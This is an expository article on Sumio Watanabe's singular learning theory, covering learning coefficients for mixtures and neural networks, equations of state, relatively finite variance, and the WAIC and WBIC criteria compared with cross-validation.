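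A typical bound concerns mixtures of H normal distributions in M dimensions, with known variances and unknown means and weights. If the data come from H₀ components, then

λ ≤ (MH₀ + H − 1)/2.

Watanabe and Watanabe (2006), in *Stochastic Complexities of Gaussian Mixtures in Variational Bayesian Approximation*, quote a 2004 result that a surplus component adds at most ½, whereas BIC adds (M + 1)/2. The increase is smaller because, when the component's weight is close to zero, its mean can be anywhere, so only the weight needs to be accurate.

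The bound can be too high because there is another way to fit the data. Suppose a mixture of two components on a line is fitted to data from one standard normal distribution. Both components can keep substantial weight if their means b₁ and b₂ are close to zero. For an exact fit, the weighted average u of the means and the spread around it must both be zero. The spread is of second order in the distance b between the means, so K behaves like u² + b⁴. The coefficient is ½ + ¼ = ¾, compared with 1 from the bound and 1½ from BIC.

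Exact values are harder to find for mixtures, partly because Hironaka's theorem needs an analytic function. Watanabe, Yamazaki and Aoyagi showed in a 2004 technical report that the Kullback–Leibler divergence K of a normal mixture is not analytic. If the true distribution is a standard normal and the model adds a component at distance b with small weight a, the coefficient of aᵏ in the expansion of K grows roughly like e^(b²k²/2), so the series diverges for every non-zero a. The group had to replace K with a sum of squared polynomials that has the same λ.

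These polynomials have the form Σ aᵢbᵢ^ℓ, one for each power ℓ. Their degrees differ, so a blow-up factors v out of one polynomial and v² or v³ out of the next, and it takes many more blow-ups to make the powers equal. In a product of matrices, every entry has the same degree in the entries of D, so one blow-up brings the same factor out of every entry.

It is also unclear which point to examine, because λ is the smallest coefficient over all true parameters, and the point that looks most singular may not attain it. In a Japanese survey, *人工知能×特異点論＝？* ("Artificial intelligence × singularity theory = ?"), Aoyagi constructs three polynomials in three variables whose values and first derivatives are all zero only at the origin. The coefficient is ¾ there but ⅔ at another point where all three polynomials are zero. She proved that for homogeneous polynomials the origin always has the smallest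 coefficient.

### One family of singularities for mixtures and networks

Networks with tanh units lead to the same polynomials Σ aᵢbᵢ^ℓ as mixtures, but only with odd ℓ, because the expansion of tanh has only odd powers. Watanabe's 1999 example with two units, where the conditions are ab + cd = 0 and ab³ + cd³ = 0, was an early case. Aoyagi named this family of singularities after the Vandermonde matrix, whose rows are successive powers of a number. Mixtures of binomial distributions also lead to singularities in this family. Aoyagi suggests that these singularities are essential for learning theory.

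With one input and one output, Aoyagi has the exact answer. For a tanh network with H hidden units and a true function of zero, her formula reduces to

λ = (H + k² + k)/(4k + 2),

where k is the largest whole number whose square is at most H. It gives ½ for one unit and ⅔ for two, in agreement with the values that Watanabe's method gave earlier. For large H it grows only like half the square root of H. A network with 100 hidden units has 200 parameters, and its learning coefficient is 5, where the classical value would be 100.

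For networks with several inputs, the Japanese survey lists exact values of λ for up to three hidden units and only a bound for a general number H. A restricted Boltzmann machine connects L binary observed units to K binary hidden units. If L is greater than K and the true weights are all zero, λ = LK/4, half the classical value.

### Newton diagrams

In 2010, Yamazaki, Aoyagi and Watanabe used the Newton diagram as a shortcut for some of these problems, applying it to mixtures of binomial distributions. Each term of a polynomial becomes a point whose coordinates are its exponents, so u² + b⁴ gives (2, 0) and (0, 4). We then take the convex hull of these points together with everything above and to the right of them. The diagonal through (1, 1) enters this region at some point (c, c), and if the polynomial is non-degenerate, λ = 1/c. For u² + b⁴, c = 4/3, which gives λ = ¾ without a blow-up.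 The multiplicity comes from the number of faces that meet at the point of entry.

Non-degeneracy is a strong condition. The polynomial (x + y)² has λ = ½, because it becomes s² in the coordinate s = x + y. Its diagram has the points (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), which would give λ = 1. The value is wrong because the diagram shows which terms occur but not how they cancel. Surplus units in a network can cancel each other in the same way, and Aoyagi reports that the singularities of learning models are typically degenerate. A diagram in the wrong coordinates still gives an upper bound on λ, but the method is most useful after someone has found good coordinates.

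### Approximating the posterior

Practitioners have to approximate the posterior even when they know λ. Variational Bayes, a popular and fast method, replaces the posterior with the closest distribution in which the parameters are independent of the hidden variables. In a mixture, the hidden variables indicate which component produced each observation. The method has its own free energy, which is never lower than the true one, and a smaller gap between the two means a better approximation.

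For normal mixtures, Watanabe and Watanabe bounded the coefficient of log n in the variational free energy. It depends on a constant φ in the prior on the weights, where a small φ favours weights near zero. If φ is at most (M + 1)/2, the coefficient is at most

(H − H₀)φ + (MH₀ + H₀ − 1)/2,

and for larger φ the bound is the value BIC uses. With a small φ the method switches surplus components off, and with a large one it uses them all. In ten dimensions, with five components, two of them real, and φ = 1, the variational bound is 13.5. The bound for exact Bayes is 12, and BIC's value is 27.

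They also ran the algorithm on 100 simulated data sets of 1,000 observations each. The measured free energy coefficient rose steadily with the number of components, but the generalization error barely changed. Under exact Bayes, the same λ governs both quantities. Variational Bayes evidently breaks that link, so comparing models by their variational free energy reveals less about prediction than the exact theory would suggest. Shinichi Nakajima and Watanabe studied the same approximation for linear networks in 2007. Much of a 2019 Cambridge textbook covers the subject, in chapters such as *Asymptotic VB Theory of Reduced Rank Regression*.

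Monte Carlo sampling targets the exact posterior, but a chain of small random steps moves slowly when the posterior lies along thin, crossing sheets. In 2008, Kenji Nagata and Watanabe studied exchange Monte Carlo, which runs several chains at different temperatures. The hot chains move freely and regularly swap positions with the cold ones. λ helps the user choose the temperatures. If we ignore the noise in the data, nK at inverse temperature β follows a gamma distribution with shape λ and mean λ/β. How often two chains swap then depends only on λ and the ratio of their temperatures, which favours temperatures in a geometric progression. Exact values of λ can also be used to test samplers, because a sampler that gets λ wrong for reduced-rank regression is not reaching the posterior.

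### Deep linear networks

Nearly twenty years after the work on two layers, Aoyagi solved the linear case for any number of layers. Her formula, published in *Neural Networks* in 2024, requires identifying the narrowest layers first and is hard to read. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024) set out to understand it in *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* and found a short equivalent. The learning coefficient is half the codimension of the set of true parameters, where the codimension is the dimension of the whole parameter space minus the dimension of the set. In the example with three hidden units, the true parameters form a 12-dimensional set in a 24-dimensional space, so λ = 6.

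For any model, λ is at most half the codimension. Deep linear networks attain this bound, so Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi call them "mildly singular". This property also explains why reduced-rank regression was tractable. The two-component mixture has codimension 2, so the bound is 1, but λ is ¾. For the network with 100 tanh units, the bound is 50 and λ is 5. In these two models the fit is flat near some true parameters, and the codimension does not measure that flatness.

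Depth lowers λ, but only up to a point. With layers of width 4 and a true matrix of zero, one layer gives λ = 8, two give 6, three give 5.5, and any larger number gives 5, while each layer adds 16 parameters. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, regards this decrease as one theoretical reason why deep linear networks work well. But a linear network computes a linear function however many layers it has, and if the true matrix has full rank, λ is 8 at every depth. λ falls because adding layers produces a prior that gives more weight to low-rank matrices, which helps only if the true matrix has low rank.

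In the same paper, Aoyagi extends the result to networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units, which Watanabe's original conditions excluded. Such a unit outputs zero for some inputs and a linear function for the rest, so the inputs divide into regions on which the network is linear. Aoyagi groups the hidden units accordingly, drops those that are inactive for every input, and obtains λ as a sum of values for linear networks. For a softmax output, which turns scores into probabilities, the only change needed is to replace the scores with their differences.

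Watanabe and Naoki Hayashi analyzed non-negative matrix factorization in 2017 and latent Dirichlet allocation, a model of topics in text, in 2020. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives bounds where exact values are still missing, and *Watanabe's Learning Coefficients in Item Response Theory* (2026) covers the models that psychologists use to score tests. Nobody has an exact learning coefficient for a network of the kind that companies deploy.

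### Amari's group and the speed of learning

Shun-ichi Amari's group at the research institute RIKEN, near Tokyo, studied how fast a single parameter setting moves during training in models with the same singularities. Watanabe studied how well these models predict when their predictions are averaged over the posterior.

The two-parameter network a·tanh(bx) shows how singularities slow training. In gradient descent, the step in a is proportional to b when b is small, and the step in b is proportional to a. Near a = b = 0 both steps are tiny, so training stalls on a plateau even when the error is large. A similar stall occurs where two hidden units have become identical. In the set of parameters where this happens, some points attract nearby training paths and others repel them, so a path can drift in, move along the set and leave much later. To address this, Amari used the natural gradient,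 which multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix. The inverse grows as the matrix degenerates, which makes up for the vanishing gradient.

Fukumizu, who had moved from Ricoh to RIKEN, found another problem. In experiments for Fukumizu (1998), *Effect of Batch Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, gradient descent on a fixed data set overtrained strongly whenever the network had surplus hidden units, meaning that its predictions got worse as training went on. This happened in both linear networks and perceptrons. Linear networks of this kind are the reduced-rank regression model, in which surplus units do so little harm under Bayesian averaging.

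Watanabe and Amari brought the two programmes together in their joint work on true distributions that lie near a singularity but not on it. According to KAKEN's 2003 report, a singular model can predict worse than a regular one in this situation if the parameter space has few dimensions, but in a space of many dimensions it predicts better whether or not the true distribution lies on the singularity.

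Network size also affects training. Amari and colleagues (2018) confirmed in *Neural Computation* that the natural gradient avoids the slowdown, but found that large networks hardly need it for this purpose. When many small singular parts interact, the attracting regions disappear, so ordinary training no longer gets stuck there.

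## Extending the theory to models that do not contain the truth

Most of the learning coefficients the Tokyo group calculated assume a realizable truth, in which some parameter of the model gives the true distribution exactly. Real data seldom come from a distribution that a network or a mixture can reproduce, so the theory's practical value depended on what happens when the truth is unrealizable. Watanabe worked on this question between his books of 2009 and 2018. AI safety researchers know these books as "the grey book" and "the green book", the nicknames DanielFilan gives in *Singular Learning Theory*, an entry on the AI safety website Alignment Forum.

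### The four formulas of the 2009 book

*Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* (2009) organizes a decade of Watanabe's results around four formulas. One is the free energy theorem, which has a penalty of λ log n. Another gives a single standard form for the log-likelihood of every singular model, and the rest of the theory follows from it.

Let w₀ be a best parameter, and let f(x, w) be log p(x|w₀)/p(x|w), the amount by which w₀ outscores w on the observation x. Write K(w) for the average of f over fresh data and Kₙ(w) for its average over the sample. If the truth is realizable, K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the earlier sections. In Hironaka's coordinates, K is a product of even powers. Its square root is u^k, short for u₁^(k₁)···u_d^(k_d), and

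Kₙ = u^(2k) − u^k · ξₙ(u)/√n.

The function ξₙ(u) contains the noise in the data. It has mean zero and becomes Gaussian as n grows. The ratio of the noise to √K was 0/0 at every true parameter in the original coordinates, but it has a definite value in the new ones. The noise therefore stays bounded relative to √K even near the singularity.

The book also has a formula for maximum likelihood, which uses only the best-fitting parameter. Let M be the average, over data sets, of half the largest value that ξ² takes on the set of true parameters. Then the fitted parameter's loss on new data exceeds the smallest possible loss L₀ by M/(2n) on average, and its loss on the training data falls below L₀ by the same amount. In a regular model M = d, the classical result. In the network a·tanh(bx) with a true function of zero, ξ² averages 2 at any single b, so its maximum over all b averages more than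 2, and M is greater than 1. Maximum likelihood therefore has a larger excess loss than Bayesian averaging, whose excess loss is λ/n = 1/(2n). In Hartigan's mixture, where the parameter t is unbounded, M is infinite.

### Equations of state

The remaining formula, the equations of state, connects quantities that a statistician can measure with one that nobody can measure directly. Watanabe introduced it in *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (2007). It concerns two ways of predicting. Bayesian prediction averages p(x|w) over the posterior, while Gibbs prediction draws one w from the posterior and uses it alone. Each has a generalization loss, which is the average of minus the log of the predicted probability on new data, and a training loss, which is the same average on the data already used. For large n, their expected values are:

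| | Generalization loss | Training loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gibbs | L₀ + (λ + ν)/n | L₀ + (λ − ν)/n |
| Bayes | L₀ + λ/n | L₀ + (λ − 2ν)/n |

The new constant ν is the singular fluctuation, which Watanabe (2009) defined in *A Limit Theorem in Singular Regression Problem*.

We can derive the table from the standard form using t = nK(w). The volume of nearly true parameters gives t a prior density proportional to t^(λ−1), up to logarithms, and the likelihood multiplies this by e^(−t + √t·ξ). The posterior average of t is n times the Gibbs excess loss on new data, and integrating by parts over t shows that it equals λ plus half the posterior average of √t·ξ. For the training data, we average t − √t·ξ instead, which gives λ minus half the average of √t·ξ.

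The Bayesian losses are lower because they average probabilities before taking the logarithm. To leading order, the reduction is half the posterior variance of log p(x|w). A further integration by parts, this time over the Gaussian noise, shows that n times this variance and √t·ξ have the same average, 2ν. The noise shifts the posterior towards parameters that happen to fit the sample, and the posterior variance measures how far the noise can shift it.

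To estimate 2ν from data, we take each observation Xᵢ, calculate the variance of log p(Xᵢ|w) as w ranges over the posterior, and add up the n variances. Watanabe calls the total V the functional variance. On average, then,

generalization loss ≈ training loss + V/n.

The right-hand side can be computed from the data and a sample of parameters from the posterior, without knowing the true distribution, λ or ν. This helped because by 2010 researchers had calculated λ for several singular models but did not know ν for them. The same relation is the basis of WAIC, the criterion that applied statisticians later adopted.

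In a regular model that contains the truth, λ and ν are both d/2. With ten parameters and 1,000 observations, the training loss is on average 0.005 below L₀, the generalization loss is 0.005 above it, and V is about 10. The gap between the two losses, d/n, corresponds to AIC's penalty of one unit of log-likelihood per parameter. In the two-parameter network with a true function of zero, λ and ν both equal ½ in the limit, so V is near 1 and, by this measure, the network overfits about as much as a regular model with one parameter.

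The relation holds only for averages over data sets. In his 2022 review, Watanabe shows that for a single data set, the excess loss on new data and the estimated excess (the estimated loss minus the loss of w₀ on the same sample) add up to 2λ/n, apart from smaller terms. So when the estimated excess is unusually low, the real excess is unusually high. Watanabe regards this as a disadvantage of the method.

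### Wrong but regular models

The proofs behind the 2009 book assumed a realizable truth. Later that year, Watanabe (2009), in *Equations of States in Statistical Learning for a Nonparametrizable and Regular Case*, dropped this assumption for models with a unique best parameter w₀ and a bowl-shaped loss around it. The coefficient λ is still d/2, but now

ν = ½ tr(IJ⁻¹),

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The matrix I is the average product of the derivatives of log p(x|w) at w₀, and J is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss there. The two matrices are equal if the model contains the truth, but usually differ if it does not. With these values of λ and ν, all four entries in the table keep the same form.

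Kei Takeuchi derived the quantity tr(IJ⁻¹) in 1976 as the right penalty for maximum likelihood in a wrong model. The network information criterion of Murata and colleagues extended it to other loss functions. Watanabe proved that V and the usual sample estimate of Takeuchi's penalty differ only by an amount of order 1/n, while each varies around the true value by about 1/√n, so the two are practically equal for large samples. But Takeuchi's formula uses the inverse of J, which does not exist in a singular model, while V can be computed without an inverse.

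Watanabe's example is a normal model with unknown mean and a variance fixed at 1, fitted to data with variance σ². Here I = σ², J = 1, λ = ½ and ν = σ²/2. Bayesian prediction has an excess loss of 1/(2n) for any σ², while maximum likelihood has σ²/(2n). The excess loss of maximum likelihood is therefore four times the Bayesian one when σ² = 4, but only a quarter of it when σ² = ¼. The Bayesian prediction is slightly wider than any distribution in the model because it allows for uncertainty about the mean, and this helps only if the data are more spread out than the model assumes. So the general advantage of Bayesian averaging in singular models that contain the truth does not extend to every wrong model.

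Watanabe's results on the equations of state now covered truths that were realizable and singular, and truths that were unrealizable and regular. They did not cover truths that were both unrealizable and singular, a case that can easily arise when a neural network is fitted to real data. He therefore went too far in concluding that the equations applied whatever the truth was.

### Relatively finite variance

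In January 2010, Watanabe (2010) addressed this case in *Asymptotic learning curve and renormalizable condition in statistical learning theory*. He found that the theory then needs a condition, which he called renormalizability, a term from physics. Suppose that all the best parameters give the same distribution p₀. Near them, the extra loss L(w) − L₀ must be at least a fixed fraction of the divergence from p₀ to p(x|w). So a parameter whose distribution differs noticeably from p₀ must also predict noticeably worse.

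His later work uses a closely related condition, relatively finite variance. It requires a constant c such that, for every w,

E[f²] ≤ c · E[f],

where the averages are over the true distribution. The right-hand side is cK(w). The condition keeps the noise in f, whose variance is at most E[f²], small wherever the average disadvantage K is small. It is also what makes the standard form possible. If f² is at most a constant times u^(2k), then f is divisible by u^k, and the noise term has no 0/0 left in it.

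Under mild assumptions, the condition holds whenever the truth is realizable. If p(x|w₀) is the true distribution, the ratio p(x|w)/p(x|w₀) = e^(−f) has an average of 1, because p(x|w) is a probability density. So K equals the average of f + e^(−f) − 1, which behaves like f²/2 when f is small, and K and E[f²] shrink at the same rate. If no parameter gives the true distribution, the average of e^(−f) need not be 1, and K can shrink much faster than E[f²]. Regular models still satisfy the condition, because both quantities are quadratic in the distance from w₀.

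| Truth and model | λ | ν | Relatively finite variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realizable, regular | d/2 | d/2 | Holds |
| Realizable, singular | At most d/2 with a positive prior | Depends on model, truth and prior | Holds |
| Unrealizable, regular | d/2 | ½ tr(IJ⁻¹) | Holds |
| Unrealizable, singular | From resolving L(w) − L₀ | Depends on model, truth and prior | May fail |

The theory can still apply when a singular model does not contain the truth. Suppose we model the data as a·tanh(bx) plus noise of variance 1, but the data are pure noise of variance 4. Every parameter gives the wrong variance, so the truth is unrealizable, but the best parameters still form the cross ab = 0. With F = a·tanh(bx), we have f = F²/2 − yF, whose average is half the average of F². The average of f² is the average of 4F² + F⁴/4, which is at most a constant times the average of f if a is bounded, so the condition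 holds. λ is still ½, but ν rises from ½ to 2, and the gap between training and generalization loss becomes 4/n instead of 1/n. Counting parameters would give a gap of 2/n.

The condition can also fail in ordinary models. One example is reduced-rank regression with two uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, two outputs and one hidden unit, which can express only matrices of rank 1. If the true matrix is diagonal with entries 2 and 1, the best approximation keeps the 2 and drops the 1, and the condition holds. If both entries are 1, the projection onto any direction in the plane is an equally good approximation. Two such projections give different distributions, so f between them has an average of zero while f² does not, and no c is large enough. The log-likelihoods for different directions then differ by random amounts of order √n, far more than λ log n. As the smaller entry approaches the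 larger one, the smallest c that satisfies the condition grows without limit, so nearly equal entries are likely to cause trouble at realistic sample sizes too. In 2022, Shuya Nagayasu and Watanabe studied the free energy of models with more than one best distribution.

### An example where the universal formulas fail

A model can have a single best distribution and still fail the condition. In Watanabe's 2010 example, the truth is the standard normal distribution in the plane, centred at the origin. The model consists of normal distributions with the same spread, centred at the points (a, √(a⁴ − a² + 1)), where a is the only parameter. The squared distance from such a point to the origin is 1 + a⁴, so a = 0 is the unique best value. For small a, these points lie very close to the unit circle, so moving a away from zero changes the distribution roughly in proportion to a but hardly changes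 how wrong it is. Here K = a⁴/2 and E[f²] is about a², so E[f²]/K goes to infinity as a approaches zero.

If the ordinary theory applied, λ would be ¼ and the losses would differ from L₀ by amounts of order 1/n. To see what happens instead, we write minus the log-likelihood relative to a = 0, leaving out smaller terms:

n·a⁴/2 − √n·a·ξ,

where ξ is a standard normal variable. This is lowest at a = (ξ/(2√n))^(1/3), which is of order n^(−1/6). Without noise, the posterior would stay within a distance of order n^(−1/4) of zero, so the noise carries it much further away than its own width in the noiseless case. The losses then differ from L₀ by amounts of order n^(−2/3) instead of 1/n. The free energy acquires a negative term of order n^(1/3), which eventually outgrows any multiple of log n.

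Bayesian prediction does slightly better than the best parameter in this example. The curve bends around the truth, so the average of several centres lies inside it, closer to the origin. As more data narrow the posterior, this benefit shrinks and the Bayesian loss approaches L₀ from below.

The equations of state still hold here to leading order. V grows like n^(1/3) instead of settling at 2ν, but V/n still equals the expected gap between the losses. Adding V/n to the training loss can therefore work even when λ no longer describes the model. Watanabe suspected that a more general law covers both cases, but he had only this one failing example and said the general case was still difficult to clarify.

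### Less geometry in the 2018 book

Watanabe's *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics* (2018) presents the subject in a different order from his 2009 book and for a wider readership. It starts with Bayesian statistics and postpones algebraic geometry to the sixth chapter. The first two chapters cover definitions and common models, and the third gives formulas that hold whatever shape the posterior has.

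The general formulas treat the losses as values of a cumulant generating function, whose derivatives at zero give the mean, the variance and higher cumulants. The argument requires relatively finite variance and enough control over the third and higher derivatives. To find how any model behaves, a reader can then identify the best parameters, check the condition on f, and calculate the free energy and the posterior mean and variance of f. The general formulas convert these into the losses.

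A 35-page chapter carries out the procedure for regular models. The next chapter, the longest at 41 pages, assumes that K is already a product of powers and derives the λ log n penalty from that. Hironaka's theorem appears only later, in one section of a 29-page chapter, where it reduces general models to the case already solved. Another 58 pages then cover sampling methods and information criteria.

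This order makes the logic easier to follow because it separates results that hold for any well-behaved posterior from those that depend on singularities. It also suits readers who only want to estimate a loss, since they can compute V without geometry. Finding the exact λ of a particular model still requires resolving its singularities, as the Tokyo group did.

The shift also fitted Watanabe's view of what a Bayesian model is. On his web page *Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Uncertainty*, he criticizes an older Bayesianism, which he dates to the 1920s to 1950s, for requiring people to believe their own model and prior. He prefers to treat both as candidates to check against data, and quotes George Box's remark that all models are wrong. His argument uses Bruno de Finetti's theorem that if the order of the observations carries no information, they behave like independent draws from some distribution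 q, which is itself random. Watanabe infers that anyone who believes in a specific model while denying any unknown q contradicts themselves. A subjective Bayesian could reply that their prior already describes their uncertainty about q, so there is no further unknown q to deny. Watanabe acknowledges that the same theorems hold under either interpretation.

### Reviews from 2022 to 2024 and the remaining assumptions

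In his 2022 review, Watanabe assumes relatively finite variance throughout, and notes that in general it fails when the truth is both unrealizable and singular. He also no longer requires K to be analytic, only to be the product of an analytic function and a positive function. In 2023 he published another review, in *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A*, on Bayesian statistics when the source of the data is unknown.

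In his 2024 review, Watanabe examines how learning changes as the sample size n grows when the model does not contain the truth. He divides the parameter space into regions, where region k has lowest loss Lₖ and coefficient λₖ. Its free energy is therefore roughly nLₖ + λₖ log n, and the posterior concentrates in the region with the lowest free energy. With a small sample, the posterior concentrates in a simple region with a low λ, even if the fit there is poor. With more data, it jumps to a region that fits better and has a higher λ. In a large network this can happen many times, because the sample never becomes large relative to the network.

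For example, suppose that one region has a loss 0.01 lower than another but a λ that is 5 higher. Their free energies are equal when 0.01n = 5 log n, at about n = 4,200. The generalization loss within a region is about Lₖ + λₖ/n, so the region with the lower loss predicts better once n passes 500. Between those two sample sizes, the posterior stays in the region that predicts worse. Watanabe notes that free energy and generalization loss can select different regions. He also notes that the posterior's jumps between regions make it hard to tell whether learning is going wrong, which he considers a problem for AI alignment.

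The results on dependent data are limited. The theory allows the inputs of a regression to be fixed in advance or to depend on one another, as long as the outputs are independent given the inputs. V then still gives the right correction for predicting new outputs at the given inputs, but leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each observation from all the others, does not. A collection of texts or time series also fits the theory if each complete sequence counts as one independent observation, but a single long series does not. In 2007, Yamazaki and colleagues had studied the related problem of training and test data that come from different distributions.

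In 2023, Nagayasu and Watanabe extended the free energy calculations to deep convolutional networks, the kind used for images. They covered networks that are larger than necessary, both with and without skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the next layers. The same year, Okuno and Yano used a version of the functional variance to estimate the generalization gap of overparameterized models. Watanabe says the information criteria for such models are still under development.

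Like the 1999 proof, the general theorems assume a bounded parameter space and a fixed model. They also assume independent observations, in the sense just described. Relatively finite variance is the hardest assumption to verify, because it depends on the unknown true distribution and nobody has a general test for it. A functional variance V that keeps rising with the sample size, as in the 2010 example, may indicate that the condition fails. But V can also rise in models that satisfy the condition, when the posterior moves to a more complex region.

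## WAIC and WBIC in applied Bayesian statistics

Statisticians have used two of Watanabe's formulas without having to resolve singularities. The widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) estimates how well a Bayesian model will predict new data, and the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC) estimates the model's free energy. Computing either one requires only parameter draws from a posterior and the log-likelihood at each draw. WAIC became a standard feature of Bayesian software, although the statisticians who promoted it soon preferred another method. WBIC has had far fewer users.

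### A calculation with three coin tosses

WAIC turns the equations of state into a recipe:

WAIC = T + V/n.

T is the Bayesian training loss, and V is the functional variance, the sum of the posterior variances of log p(Xᵢ|w).

Suppose a coin lands heads, heads, tails, and the posterior consists of three equally likely values for the probability of heads: 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

| Toss | Probability under each draw | Average | −log of average | Variance of log |
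|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.511 | 0.0808 |
| Heads | 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.511 | 0.0808 |
| Tails | 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.916 | 0.2058 |

The fourth column averages to T = 0.646. The last column adds up to V = 0.367, so V/n = 0.122 and WAIC = T + V/n = 0.768. Many programs multiply WAIC by 2n, which gives 4.61 here. Real analyses use thousands of draws.

Leave-one-out cross-validation estimates the same loss by predicting each toss from the other two. It can reuse the original posterior draws, because removing a toss divides each draw's weight by the probability of that toss under the draw. The loss for a toss is then the logarithm of the average of 1/p(Xᵢ|w) over the original draws. This is 0.591 for each head and 1.117 for the tail, an average of 0.766 per toss. WAIC differs from this average by only 0.002.

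### The theorem of 2010

Watanabe (2010) proved in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion* that the Bayes cross-validation loss and WAIC differ by an amount of order 1/n², in both singular and regular models. This holds for individual data sets, not only on average.

The proof uses the function F(α), the average over observations of the logarithm of the posterior mean of p(Xᵢ|w)^α. The training loss is −F(1), the leave-one-out loss is F(−1), and V/n is the second derivative of F at zero. The expansions of WAIC and the leave-one-out loss in derivatives of F at zero agree up to the third derivative, then differ by one twelfth of the fourth derivative. The k-th derivative is of order n^(−k/2), so this difference is of order 1/n².

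Only that last step needs singular learning theory. In a regular model, the sizes follow from the normal shape of the posterior. For singular models, Watanabe needed the standard form of the log-likelihood and the condition of relatively finite variance to derive them, though users don't encounter any of this when they compute WAIC.

Watanabe tested the theorem on a tanh network with three hidden units and 18 parameters, although one hidden unit was enough to represent the true distribution. Over 100 data sets of 200 observations each, the average generalization error was 0.0264, WAIC's estimate of it was 0.0278, and the leave-one-out estimate was 0.0298. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.996.

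The deviance information criterion (DIC), then the usual choice of applied Bayesians, gave an average of −35.1. DIC measures fit at the average of the posterior draws, and in a singular model the average of parameters that fit well can fit poorly. In the network a·tanh(bx), for example, the equivalent parameters (1, 1) and (−1, −1) average to (0, 0), which gives the zero function.

### Adoption through Stan and textbooks

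Applied statisticians learned of WAIC largely from *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* (Gelman, Hwang and Vehtari, 2013). Gelman and his coauthors called it the "Watanabe-Akaike information criterion" and preferred it to AIC and DIC, mainly because it evaluates the prediction a Bayesian would use, averaged over the posterior, whereas AIC and DIC evaluate a single parameter setting. They added that it works for singular models.

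None of the review's three examples is a mixture or a neural network. One uses a regression with three parameters to predict the incumbent party's vote share in 15 US presidential elections from income growth. The choice of criterion hardly matters in a model this regular. On the scale that multiplies by 2n, AIC is 86.6, DIC is 87.0, WAIC is 87.2, and leave-one-out cross-validation is 87.6.

The third edition of *Bayesian Data Analysis*, a standard textbook by Andrew Gelman and five co-authors, included WAIC in 2013. Many scientists learned about it from Richard McElreath's popular *Statistical Rethinking*, published in 2016. On his blog, Gelman (2014) presented work with Aki Vehtari on computing WAIC and cross-validation in Stan, a free program for fitting Bayesian models. Their R package, loo, then made the calculation routine. Stan users still had to write out the log-likelihood of each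 observation, because Stan works only with the total.

### The case for cross-validation

Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, who wrote the package, soon advised against using WAIC as the first choice. Their 2015 paper, *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC*, recommended a stabilized version of the reweighting in the coin example. Plain reweighting can fail because a draw that makes an observation very improbable gets an enormous weight, and the weights can have infinite variance. Their method, Pareto-smoothed importance sampling (PSIS), fits a standard heavy-tailed distribution to the largest 20% of the weights and replaces them with smoother values from the fit.

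The fit's shape parameter k, which measures how heavy the tail is, also helps show when the estimate is unreliable. The authors found the estimates good up to about k = 0.7. Above that, they suggest refitting the model without the observation, using fewer and larger held-out groups, or choosing a more robust model. In a regression on leukemia survival, the PSIS estimate for one patient did not converge however many draws they took, but k stayed above 1, which revealed the failure. For WAIC they had only a rule of thumb from simulations, which is to distrust it if the variance for any single observation exceeds 0.4.

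Their other objection is that the terms in which the two expansions differ, though negligible for large n, can be large with a weak prior or an influential observation. WAIC then stays too close to the training loss. They showed this with data from a study of test coaching in eight schools, using a model that gives each school its own effect, with a common normal prior. They multiplied the measured effects by factors from 0.1 to 4 but left the standard errors unchanged. All methods largely agreed up to a factor of about 1.5, after which WAIC increasingly departed from exact cross-validation.

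We can see why in the extreme case, where the schools differ so much that the common prior is almost uninformative. Each school's posterior then depends on its own single measurement. The variance of the log-likelihood is ½ per school, which is above the 0.4 limit, and V is about 4. Cross-validation has to predict each school without its measurement, so its loss grows without bound as the differences between schools increase.

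WAIC's penalty of ½ is still correct for predicting a second measurement at the same school, as Gelman and colleagues had calculated for a single normal observation. Cross-validation instead estimates how well the model predicts results at a school that nobody has measured. The 2010 theorem does not apply here because it keeps the model fixed as n grows, while this model gains a parameter with every observation.

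### Where Watanabe thinks the two differ

*Information criteria and cross validation for Bayesian inference* (Watanabe, 2021) compares the methods for singular models, for data with a leverage point, and for choosing a prior. A leverage point is an observation whose input is so extreme that it largely determines the fit.

WAIC and leave-one-out cross-validation can give different results when one observation has high leverage. An example is a regression line through the origin, with noise of variance 1 and a flat prior on the slope. An observation's leverage is its squared input divided by the sum of all the squared inputs. If one observation has leverage 0.9, the average loss for a new output at the same input is 0.82, omitting a constant common to all three figures given here. WAIC's estimate for that point averages 0.84, but the leave-one-out estimate averages 1.65 because it excludes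 the observation that largely determines the slope. The raw importance weights used to approximate the leave-one-out estimate also have infinite variance whenever the leverage exceeds ½.

This is why V remains the right correction when the inputs are fixed, as in a designed experiment. If future inputs will come from the same distribution as the observed ones, cross-validation has the stronger guarantee, because its average equals the expected generalization loss with n − 1 observations at every sample size, whereas WAIC's guarantee requires large n. Choosing a prior is difficult with either method, since in a regular model the prior affects the loss only in terms smaller than 1/n.

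The manual page for loo's *waic* function still recommends PSIS instead, because PSIS provides diagnostics. That advice suits a general-purpose package, whose users often do not know whether their data contain an influential observation.

### WBIC and the temperature 1/log n

WBIC is the average of nLₙ(w) over a modified posterior, where n is the number of observations and Lₙ(w) is the average of −log p(Xᵢ|w) over the data. The modified posterior uses the likelihood raised to the power β = 1/log n, which is about 0.145 for a thousand observations. Physicists call β an inverse temperature, and a small β gives a flatter posterior.

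To see why this temperature works, let F(β) be minus the logarithm of the integral of the prior times the likelihood raised to the power β. F is 0 at β = 0 and equals the free energy at β = 1, and its derivative is the average of nLₙ(w) at inverse temperature β. The free energy is therefore the mean of this derivative over β from 0 to 1. The derivative decreases as β increases, so it equals the free energy at exactly one β.

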